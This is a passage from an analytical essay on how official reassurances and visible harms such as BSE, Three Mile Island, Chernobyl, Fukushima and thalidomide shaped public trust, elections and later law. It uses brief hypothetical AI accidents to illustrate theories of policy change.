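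Taxpayers carried much of the cost of the BSE crisis. The government paid to slaughter cattle over thirty months old, which were the most likely to be infectious, and to keep them out of food. The scheme killed about 2.6 million animals in its first eighteen months, according to National Audit Office figures reported in *BSE costs set to top £3.5bn* (Tasker, 1998). By October 1998 ministers expected the crisis to cost the public £4.6 billion over six years, of which the European Community would repay about 45 percent (Hansard, 1998).

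Shoppers came back sooner than the government expected. When consumption was still about 15 percent below normal, the agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, told a trade lunch that he foresaw "a permanent decline in beef eating", according to The Independent's *Beef sales 'never likely to make full recovery'*. By about the end of 2000, British beef sales had passed their pre-crisis level, according to a fact sheet in the trade publication Just Food.

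These are the costs of the harm as a whole, and most of them would have followed even if no minister had said beef was safe. The European Union would still have banned exports, and the British government would still have had to slaughter the older cattle. The fall in sales is the most likely to show an effect of the false reassurance, since shoppers angry at being misled might avoid beef more than those who were only frightened. But beef sales also fell steeply in the spring of 1996 in Germany, where the government had spent years pressing for restrictions on British beef. Fear of the disease alone can apparently account for a large drop.

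### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

Tony Blair's Labour government, which took office in May 1997, set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. The inquiry published its sixteen-volume report in October 2000. By then 77 people had died, and ministers announced a compensation fund for victims on the day the report came out, as the Los Angeles Times recorded in *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*.

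The inquiry largely cleared the Conservatives of dishonesty. It concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE" and had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. It also rejected the popular suspicion that the Ministry of Agriculture had favored farmers at the expense of consumers. It considered most of the precautions sensible, though some came late and officials enforced some of them badly.

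The inquiry found that ministers and officials worded their reassurances to prevent an alarmist public over-reaction, which worried them more than the disease because they thought the risk was remote. It called this campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the announcement came in 1996, the inquiry said, "the public felt that they had been betrayed" and lost confidence in what governments told them about risk. It advised governments to admit uncertainty, to stop playing down precautions just because a risk is unproven, and to trust the public to respond rationally to openness.

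In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (2001), the Labour agriculture minister, Nick Brown, drew attention to the inquiry's finding that ministers had known since February 24, 1988, a year before the Southwood report, that some civil servants were worried about a link to human health, and had not told the public. Brown had a partisan interest in the point, but the date comes from the inquiry. Ministers may have honestly believed that the worried officials were wrong, but someone who learned about those officials in 2000 could still reasonably feel deceived.

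The BSE case suggests that people can feel betrayed by a reassurance even when the speaker believed it. If so, reassurance can add to the political damage even when the politician is sincere. The evidence for this is weaker than the inquiry's authority implies, though. Phillips and his colleagues were experts in establishing who had written which memo, but their statement about the public's feelings is a judgment by well-informed observers. They couldn't compare those feelings with the reaction to a government that had said nothing.

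### Trust, and a new agency

Polls showed little change in trust in ministers. When MORI asked British adults whether they trusted government ministers to tell the truth, barely more than one in ten said they did in 1993, and about the same proportion did in 1997. Trust was already so low that a broken promise could not have reduced it much. But the question was about ministers in general, so trust in what they said about food could have fallen without changing the result.

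Politicians moved responsibility for food safety to an independent agency, the clearest sign that they thought trust had collapsed. Before the 1997 election, Blair asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design it. Parliament passed the law in 1999, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, taking over from a ministry that also promoted farming. Just Food describes the agency as "set up in response to the BSE crisis". That is mostly right, but an *E. coli* outbreak in Scotland in late 1996, which killed about twenty people, added to the pressure.

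When the Phillips report came out six months later, the agency responded with a statement that Just Food reproduced. It says "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so," which fairly describes conditional reassurance. It also promises that nobody will ever again withhold vital information about food safety from the public. This promise is a categorical reassurance about the agency's own conduct, so a single cover-up would break it.

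Reassurance may have influenced what kind of reform took place more than whether it happened. After an ordinary food scandal, Parliament might have settled for stricter slaughterhouse rules. Instead, it took the power to advise the public away from ministers because people no longer believed them. People would have had less reason to lose that trust if the government had said nothing.

### Did BSE help defeat the Conservatives?

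On May 1, 1997, the Conservatives lost office after eighteen years. They won 31 percent of the vote to Labour's 43 and kept only 165 seats in Parliament. Ministers' assurances that beef was safe may not have caused the defeat.

Labour used BSE to attack the government. In February 1997 it forced a vote of censure on Hogg over his handling of the crisis, which the government narrowly survived. Two months before the election, a minister said that BSE schemes had cost £949 million since the previous April, and the Labour MP Tom Cox told her that the rising figures showed "total incompetence" (Hansard, 1997). The crisis also drew the Conservatives into a public quarrel with the rest of Europe over the export ban, when Europe already divided their party. All this probably lost them at least some votes.

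But Labour's lead began long before the announcement. The Conservatives had fallen far behind after September 1992, when a currency crisis forced Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism and badly damaged the party's reputation for managing the economy. MORI polls put Labour more than twenty points ahead in early 1996, before the announcement. The lead was no bigger that summer, and at the 1997 election it was about twelve and a half points. Polls at the time tended to overstate Labour's support, so the Conservatives recovered less than these figures suggest. Still, Labour's lead did not jump in the spring of 1996, as it should have if BSE had a large effect.

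If BSE moved one voter in fifty directly from the Conservatives to Labour, which seems a generous estimate, Labour's lead without it would have been eight and a half points instead of twelve and a half, and Blair would still have become prime minister comfortably.

The politicians who had reassured the public also suffered little individually. Gummer became environment secretary in 1993, before the harm was visible, but he also held his seat in 1997, with a much smaller majority, and stayed in the Commons until he retired in 2010. He later chaired the government's climate advisory committee for more than a decade. Dorrell and Hogg kept their seats too. All three seats were fairly safe, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened in a close race. But Gummer's case does show that a politician can be closely identified with a famous failed reassurance and still have a long career.

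BSE did less harm in Germany than in Britain, but German ministers fared worse. Germany had long presented its cattle as free of BSE, until tests in November 2000 found the disease in an animal born there. In January 2001 the agriculture minister, Karl-Heinz Funke, and the health minister, Andrea Fischer, both resigned, although no German had died of the human disease. Their critics accused them of ignoring warnings as well as giving false comfort, so even here the effect of the failed reassurance is hard to separate from that of bad handling. But the contrast with Britain suggests that timing matters a good deal. Funke was still in his job when Germany's reassurance failed, whereas Gummer had left the agriculture ministry almost three years before Britain's did.

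### Did BSE turn Britain against genetically modified food?

The other major claim is that the damage spread to a different technology, genetically modified (GM) food, which reached British shops at almost the same time as the BSE announcement. By 1999 newspapers were calling it "Frankenstein food", and supermarkets were removing it from their own-brand products. Ministers said that GM food was safe, and Blair let it be known that he ate it himself, much as Gummer had with beef. On this account, the public distrusted these assurances because it had heard similar ones about beef.

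The best evidence for the claim comes from discussion groups about GM food that Robin Grove-White and colleagues at Lancaster University ran across England for *Uncertain World* (1997). Participants brought up BSE without prompting, as a reason to doubt official assurances that the new foods were safe. They thought the two cases were similar because in both, experts found no evidence of harm and the consequences might take years to appear.

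The timing fits less well with the idea that the BSE crisis turned British people against GM food. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labeled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well for more than two years after the BSE announcement. George Gaskell and colleagues' analysis of the EU's Eurobarometer surveys found that in autumn 1996, half a year after the announcement, only about a third of British people with a settled view opposed GM food. By 1999 opposition had risen to just over half. In the meantime, unlabeled shipments of GM soya had arrived from America, a scientist had made a disputed claim on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and newspapers had campaigned fiercely against GM food.

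Evidence from other countries further weakens the claim. Austrians were far more hostile to GM food than the British in 1996, and Greeks were by 1999, though neither country had yet found BSE in its own herds. Their hostility therefore didn't come from a broken promise by their own ministers about domestic beef.

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), a study by Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile the discussion groups with the surveys. The researchers held groups in five countries and heard about BSE in all of them. But they listed the idea that BSE had caused people's distrust as one of the myths policymakers believed. Participants saw BSE as typical of how governments behave, and would have been suspicious without it.

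BSE probably didn't create British opposition to GM food, since opposition stayed low when memories of the announcement were freshest. People don't always know where their own suspicions come from, however. BSE did give campaigners a well-known example to use once people had something to be angry about. A failed reassurance can thus have little effect at first and later weaken another, even when a different party is in power and the later claim is much better founded. Much of the public didn't believe Blair's ministers about the approved GM foods. The ministers were probably right, as scientific reviews have since found no sign that these foods are more dangerous than ordinary ones.

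## How did nuclear accidents change public opinion and elections?

The BSE crisis mostly took place in one country, so nobody can say how British voters would have reacted to the same disease under a more candid government. Nuclear accidents allow a slightly better comparison, because people in dozens of countries saw the news from Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and their governments had made different promises and responded differently. The comparison is still rough, because researchers have measured opinions and radiation doses much more carefully than reassurances.

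### Three Mile Island, 1979

In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American safety regulator, published a study of how likely reactor accidents were. The commission's press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. After complaints from Congress, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. On January 18, 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

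Ten weeks later, on March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation got out. That morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that everything was under control. By the afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had led the state to believe. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area.

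President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission concluded that the main failings were human, such as poor training and confusing procedures. It traced many of them to a belief that the plants were already safe enough, which had hardened over years without a public injury. It wanted the industry to assume that nuclear power is potentially dangerous. People who ran reactors had little reason to prepare for an accident they didn't expect, just as British slaughterhouse workers who thought spinal cord was harmless had little reason to be careful with it.

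Support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident, then partly recovered. In Harris polls, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point just afterwards. Their lead was back to 19 points by August, vanished again around the time of the Kemeny report, and stood at 12 in January 1980, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls. Majorities also accused Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, of concealing the danger. Yet in the week after the accident, 67 percent of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, compared with 64 percent six months earlier. Evidently, people could believe that a company had misled them without changing their minds about its technology.

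Opponents did eventually overtake supporters. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* reports that in another series, by Cambridge Reports, supporters led by 53 percent to 29 just before the accident, and opponents later reached a majority for the first time. This must have taken a while, because Resources for the Future still found a plurality in favor in the same series during the first nine months. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed only after Chernobyl. Even that didn't last forever. By 2025, 61 percent favored nuclear energy, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

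Reactor order records don't support the claim, made in many accounts, that the accident also ended American reactor building. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
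| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Utilities had cancelled 124 reactor orders by 2003, 53 of them before 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, attribute the collapse mainly to economics. Electricity demand grew about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil shock and about 3 percent a year afterward, which left utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Costs were already climbing before the accident, and interest rates reached about 20 percent soon after it. Koomey and Hultman also give some weight to lost credibility, since the industry had assured Americans that such an accident couldn't happen. They think the loss of credibility did lasting harm, separate from the cost of new safety rules, but they have no way to measure it.

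The government responded with stricter inspections and better training for operators. The industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because it feared that another serious accident anywhere would destroy it, as Brookings (2016) recounts. Nobody shut down the existing fleet, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already started. When opponents in Maine forced a vote in September 1980 on closing the state's only nuclear plant, about 59 percent of voters chose to keep it open.

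### Chernobyl, 1986

In February 1986 *Soviet Life*, a magazine the Soviet government published for American readers, quoted Ukraine's power minister as saying that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. On April 26 a reactor at Ukraine's Chernobyl plant exploded during a test. The Soviet authorities told the public nothing for two days, and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The accident killed 31 people in the short term, and rain brought radioactive material down on much of Europe.

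Western governments then offered reassurances of their own. West Germany's interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, said on television that any danger to Germans was absolutely out of the question. Measurements by local officials in the south of the country directly contradicted the national government's claims (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988, *Chernobyl's Other Legacy*). In France, where officials maintained that the fallout was harmless, 63 percent of people thought the government wasn't telling the truth.

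Hohenemser and Renn compared polls from eleven countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose in all of them, by about 30 points in Finland and Greece, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. It tended to rise more in countries where the average radiation dose was higher, with a correlation of 0.82. If we take that figure literally, differences in dose account for about two-thirds of the variation between countries, which leaves at most a third for everything else, including what politicians had said. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few countries, but it fits the claim that harm causes backlash better than the stronger claim that reassurance makes the backlash worse.

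The clearest exception is Greece, where opinion moved further than in Austria or West Germany even though it received less fallout. Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, suggests that people who have already taken a position are less affected by bad news, while an accident prompts people without one to choose a side. Up to 30 percent of Greeks had no opinion on nuclear power before the accident. In countries where nearly everyone had a view, such as Britain and the United States, he expected opinion to drift back.

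A year after the accident, opposition had fallen from its peak in every country, but on average almost half of the increase remained. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), which surveyed the same Dutch people repeatedly, found that they considered a catastrophic accident increasingly likely until the end of 1987, long after Chernobyl had stopped being front-page news.

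Trust in governments didn't follow the pattern a reassurance penalty would suggest. About 60 percent of West Germans said the federal government was at least partly trustworthy on Chernobyl, despite Zimmermann's mistake. Renn reports that 70 percent or more of people in France and Italy distrusted their governments. But the French had already distrusted their government before Chernobyl, and France kept its reactors.

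Voters were also slow to punish pro-nuclear parties. The Dutch held a national election on May 21, less than four weeks after the explosion. The governing Christian Democrats, who had planned new nuclear plants, gained nine seats and stayed in power, though they then shelved the plants. In June, only days after Chancellor Helmut Kohl created a federal environment ministry, his party lost its absolute majority in the West German state of Lower Saxony but kept power there with a coalition partner. Kohl won the federal election of January 1987, though the Greens' share of the vote rose from 5.6 to 8.3 percent.

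In November 1987, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power, and roughly 70 to 80 percent supported the anti-nuclear side on each. The questions were technical and none asked whether to close the plants, but the government treated the result as a mandate to close them and had shut every reactor by 1990.

### The Japanese safety myth

In Japan, utilities and officials told the towns that hosted nuclear plants that a severe accident would not happen, a claim critics later called the "safety myth". Because the reassurance was categorical, it became hard to improve safety without appearing to contradict it. A town that had agreed to host a plant because it was told the plant was perfectly safe might ask why the plant now needed a higher seawall, or why residents should practice an evacuation.

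In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the coast north of Tokyo. That was far higher than the plant could withstand, but managers put off acting while they sought more study. On March 11, 2011, a huge earthquake set off a tsunami about 14 meters high, which flooded the plant and cut its power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

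The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima accident, with ten members including two doctors, a seismologist and a resident of the area. It held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Its July 2012 report blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" (quoted in DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster*, 2012) and found that the company and the regulators could have foreseen the direct causes. TEPCO had known that the reactors needed upgrades but chose not to make them, and the regulator had gone along with this. The commission declined to blame any individual (Utility Week, *Fukushima report damns industry regulators and safety culture for manmade disaster*), which made it harder to say who should be held responsible for the failure.

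Three months later, TEPCO's internal reform group admitted that the company had worried that new measures against severe accidents would make local people think the existing plants were unsafe, and would strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. TEPCO had an interest in showing that it had reformed, but the admission was embarrassing and therefore fairly credible. It is better evidence than anything in the BSE files that reassurance can stop people from taking precautions, and so contribute to the harm they were told would not happen.

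### Germany changes its mind

In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to close Germany's reactors by about 2022. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU) and Free Democrats (FDP) extended the reactors' working lives by an average of twelve years. Stefan Mappus, the CDU premier of the southwestern state of Baden-Württemberg, had pushed for an even longer extension. That December he had the state buy a large stake in EnBW, the utility that ran the nuclear plants there.

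On March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake, 60,000 people formed a human chain between Stuttgart, the state capital, and a nuclear plant 45 kilometers away (Neumann, 2011, *How the Greens took Baden-Württemberg*). Campaigners had planned the protest before the accident. On March 14 Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the next day she announced that the oldest reactors would shut immediately. Mappus, who faced an election on March 27, supported her.

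The new position was not very convincing. Three days before the vote, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, reported that the federal economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, had told industrialists that the moratorium had to do with the coming elections. He said the minutes of the meeting misquoted him.

On March 27 the Greens won 24.2 percent, about twice their share in 2006. The CDU remained the largest party with 39.0 percent, but its partner, the FDP, fell to 5.3 percent. Together the Greens and Social Democrats won 47.3 percent to the CDU and FDP's 44.3, and the CDU lost a state it had led since 1953. Winfried Kretschmann became Germany's first Green state premier, and he won again in 2016 and 2021.

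That spring Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear risk. On June 30 the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors shut and close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Did Fukushima decide the election in Baden-Württemberg?

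*German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat* (Baetz, 2011) reports that representatives of all the parties said at the time that the Japanese crisis had overshadowed the vote. The margin was only three points, so even a small effect would have been enough to change the result. OSW (2011), a Polish research center, cites survey estimates that 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former FDP voters switched to the Greens. If half of them had stayed with their parties, the two sides would have been about level.

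But some of them would have left anyway. A bitter dispute over rebuilding Stuttgart's main railway station had lifted the Greens to around 30 percent in some polls in autumn 2010. They had slipped to about 20 percent shortly before the accident, which suggests that Fukushima added roughly four points to their result, much less than their total gain since 2006. Turnout also rose from 53.4 to 66.2 percent. The CDU won the votes of about 26 percent of everyone entitled to vote, up from 24 percent in 2006. Mappus lost mainly because even more new voters turned out for his opponents.

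Researchers have tried to isolate the accident's effect by using surveys that were already under way. Jan Goebel and colleagues (2015) compared people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain who were interviewed before the accident with those interviewed after it. Support for the Greens rose significantly in Germany, but in the other two countries it did so only among people who lived near a reactor. This design is good at separating the accident's effect from slower trends such as the railway dispute, but it can't separate it from the effect of Merkel's moratorium, which began within days.

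Other German elections that year make it doubtful that voters were punishing the party that had reassured them. In neighboring Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day, the Greens also rose, to 15.4 percent. But the CDU gained votes there, as the Australian news site Crikey pointed out, and the Social Democrats, who opposed nuclear power, lost heavily. The premiership did not pass to another party in any of the five other German states that voted in 2011 after the accident. If voters had wanted to punish the CDU for calling reactors safe, they would probably have done so in more than one state. They may instead have blamed Mappus personally, since he had promoted nuclear power more loudly than most of his colleagues and ran a state with working reactors. Rhineland-Palatinate had none, and the CDU was in opposition there.

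The change of course may have lost votes too. The Martens Centre's *Regional elections in Germany* argues that Mappus would have survived without Fukushima, and that Merkel's party lost credibility with both its own supporters and swing voters, partly by speeding up the phase-out after the accident. The Martens Centre is the think tank of the European party to which the CDU belongs, so it had some reason to prefer an explanation based on bad luck and bad tactics, but the explanation is plausible. When a politician praises reactors in February and closes them in March, voters may distrust both the praise and the reversal, and an election result can't show which mattered more.

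Merkel recovered quickly. In the 2013 federal election her party won 41.5 percent, its best result in more than twenty years, while the Greens fell to 8.4 percent. She had deprived her opponents of their best issue by giving them what they had demanded.

### Where little changed

Public opinion in most countries changed less than events in Germany suggest. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzed a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries, not including Japan, from the first weeks after the accident. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51 to 46.5 percent. This probably overstates the change, because respondents were reminded of the disaster before they were asked to recall their earlier view.

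Latré and colleagues tried to explain why opinion changed more in some countries than in others. Neither having nuclear plants nor press freedom made a difference. Support fell further in countries that were building new reactors, but that result disappeared when they left out China and Russia. In China, support fell by 14 points, and the government paused approvals for new plants but resumed them in 2012. The American regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident. Britain, where other surveys found little or no change in opinion, also went ahead with plans for new plants.

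Japan is the most surprising case, because the public turned against nuclear power but voted out the party that promised to end it. By 2012, 70 percent of Japanese people wanted to rely less on nuclear power, up from 44 percent in spring 2011, according to the Pew Research Center. The governing Democratic Party promised to phase out nuclear power during the 2030s. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed for most of the period in which the safety myth took hold, made no such promise. On December 16, 2012, the LDP won 294 of 480 seats, and the Democrats fell to 57. Naoto Kan, who was prime minister during the accident and then turned against nuclear power, lost his district.

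The LDP's share of the party vote barely rose, from 26.7 to 27.6 percent, and opponents of nuclear power split their votes among several parties, so the result wasn't an endorsement of reactors. Many voters cared more about the economy and the Democrats' other broken promises. They also tended to judge whoever was in office when the disaster happened, a habit political scientists call retrospective voting. The LDP had given the reassurances, but it was out of power when they failed. By contrast, the German agriculture minister who resigned over BSE was in office when the reassurances there failed.

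The reactors restarted slowly after the victory. New safety rules, court cases and the need for local consent kept all of them idle from September 2013 to August 2015. By the end of 2024, Japan had restarted 14 of the 54 it had before the accident. The safety myth may have added to the delay, since a governor who had once accepted a promise from TEPCO would want much more before accepting another. Restarts didn't have majority support in the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper's polls until 2023.

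### What the shutdowns cost

A backlash can do more harm than the danger it responds to. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power plants would have run if the government had not closed reactors after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They conclude that the shutdown could only have been worthwhile if the risk or cost of a nuclear accident was much greater than usually estimated.

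In 2021 the German government agreed to pay utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. Bauer, Braun and Kvasnicka (2013), in *Distant Event, Local Effects?*, found that Fukushima reduced house prices by almost 6 percent near German nuclear plants that had been operating before the accident.

In Japan, utilities replaced nuclear power with imported gas, oil and coal. The government estimated the extra fuel cost at ¥3.6 trillion, about $36 billion, in the 2013 financial year alone, when fuel was expensive. Electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to just over a quarter of the population. The government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The evacuation was much deadlier.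 Authorities in Fukushima prefecture have linked more than 2,300 deaths to the stress and disruption of the disaster, many of them among frail people who had to leave hospitals and nursing homes.

These estimates depend heavily on what would otherwise have happened. The German and Japanese studies compare real reactors with the same reactors switched off, which is reasonable, though some of the Japanese reactors would have had to close for safety work anyway. The figures for the United States are much less reliable. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky estimates that Americans could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if nuclear power had replaced fossil fuels. But American utilities ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before Three Mile Island, so most of that expansion probably wouldn't have happened even without the accident.

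Hardly any voters based their choice on the deaths caused by closing reactors, because a death from coal smoke or a cold apartment looks like any other death from heart or lung disease, and only statistics can connect it with a closed reactor. Closing a safe plant is therefore less politically risky than keeping it open, even when closing it kills more people.

### Why some reversals lasted

Germany and Italy closed all their reactors and kept them closed. In both countries, opponents were already organized and could turn a few months of alarm into a binding decision. The German Greens had been in parliament for most of the time since 1983 and had already passed one phase-out law, so Merkel only had to return to something close to a policy she had abandoned months before. Italians could force a national vote by collecting signatures. In another such vote in June 2011, three months after Fukushima,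 about 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to build new plants. French opponents had no comparable way to force a decision and no major party on their side.

How much electricity a country would lose also mattered. Nuclear plants produced about 4 percent of Italy's power in the mid-1980s and 22 percent of Germany's in 2010, compared with 76 percent of France's. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum in 1980 in which every option involved an eventual phase-out, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. But by the late 1980s reactors supplied almost half of Sweden's electricity, which made a phase-out difficult. The country closed one of its twelve reactors in 1999 and another in 2005. Parliament abandoned the phase-out in 2010, and six reactors are still running.

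With so few countries, other explanations could fit the same facts, but how firmly leaders had reassured the public is not a promising one. French officials told people that the fallout from Chernobyl was harmless, most of the public didn't believe them, and France went on building reactors. Japanese officials gave the most sweeping reassurances of all before the Fukushima accident, yet Japan is restarting its plants. Germany has closed all its plants, although no German reactor ever had a comparable accident. Even there, opinion has turned. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, 59 percent of Germans told pollsters for the broadcaster ARD that the decision was wrong.

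## When does a visible harm change the law, and when does the anger fade?

Public anger over an accident usually fades, but a law passed in response can last for decades. Germany's nuclear phase-out law, for example, outlasted the public alarm that produced it. The effect of a visible harm on policy therefore depends largely on what legislators pass while people are still angry.

### Why the public loses interest

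In *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that he thought most domestic problems in the United States went through. It has five stages:

1. A problem is serious and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem soon.
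3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem or get bored with it, and a newer problem attracts their attention.
5. The problem returns to the news only occasionally, but the agencies and programs it gave rise to usually survive.

Downs expected this to happen when a problem hurts only a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many or powerful people, and when it isn't exciting enough to hold attention on its own. A driverless taxi accident fits these conditions well, because it injures few people, many others like the service, and the public soon loses interest in a single crash. Mass unemployment caused by AI would fit them badly, because the people who lost their jobs would keep thinking about it.

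Downs offered no data, but Peters and Hogwood looked for his cycle in the structure of the American federal government (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by decade and subject. For most subjects, these changes had a clear peak, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. Welfare, for example, had 8 percent of its changes in the 1950s, 40 percent in the 1960s and 28 percent in the 1970s.

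In five policy areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that public attention creates institutions that outlast it. Housing is an exception. Activity there peaked in the 1940s and was no higher afterwards than before. The federal government also grew enormously over those fifty years, which would explain some of the increase anyway. Figures for whole decades can't show whether the public loses interest within weeks or years.

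### How a disaster gets a law passed

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published a theory of why governments ignore a problem for years and then suddenly act on it (summarized in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). Kingdon thought that three things develop more or less independently: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political situation, including who holds power and the mood of the country. When all three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which a major change is possible.

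Suppose an AI program sends home a hospital patient who is having a heart attack, and everyone in the state hears about it. If a legislator already has a bill that requires hospitals to test such programs, and the governor faces an election, the bill may pass within weeks. If no bill exists, the public may move on before anyone writes one. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, draws on Kingdon to list several ways such an opportunity can end. The problem may seem to be fixed, the crisis may pass, an important official may leave, or supporters may fail to agree on a single proposal.

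A disaster can open a policy window. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. As DeLeo and colleagues quote his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

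Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, although hurricanes were more frequent. Seismologists and engineers had organized to ask for research and better building standards after each earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), based on the same research, adds that after a disaster some groups try to contain the issue while others try to expand it.

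Oil spills moved Congress more than nuclear accidents did. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, television showed dead birds and blackened beaches, and nobody could dispute the damage. Congress, which had argued about oil spill bills for well over a decade, passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The accident at Three Mile Island left nothing comparable to film, so the industry could say the plant's safety systems had worked, while its opponents said Pennsylvania had narrowly escaped a catastrophe.

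A lot of attention doesn't guarantee a law. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which regularly dominate American politics but seldom change policy, because each side promotes its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity to change policy, and that experience usually has to build up over several events. Even when a law passes, it may only increase funding for existing programs.

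This research suggests that a law should be more likely after a harm when people can identify with the victims, the culprit is clear, an organized group is ready to act, and someone has already drafted a bill.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, began hearings on the American drug industry. He was mainly interested in high prices and misleading advertisements. His bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and would have increased price competition. Kefauver lacked the votes, and in the early summer of 1962 his opponents gutted the bill at a secret meeting he knew nothing about, as the reporter Morton Mintz recalls in Nieman Reports.

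Meanwhile, doctors in Germany and Australia had connected thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, with babies born without properly formed arms or legs. More than 10,000 such babies were born worldwide. The drug had never gone on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe.

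One of Kefauver's aides gave Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which published Mintz's article on July 15, 1962. Kefauver did this to revive a bill that was losing momentum, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Reporters and senators then learned that the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients as part of a supposed trial. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 affected American births, while Mintz reports ten. Both houses of Congress passed the revised bill unanimously on October 2, eleven weeks after the article appeared, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

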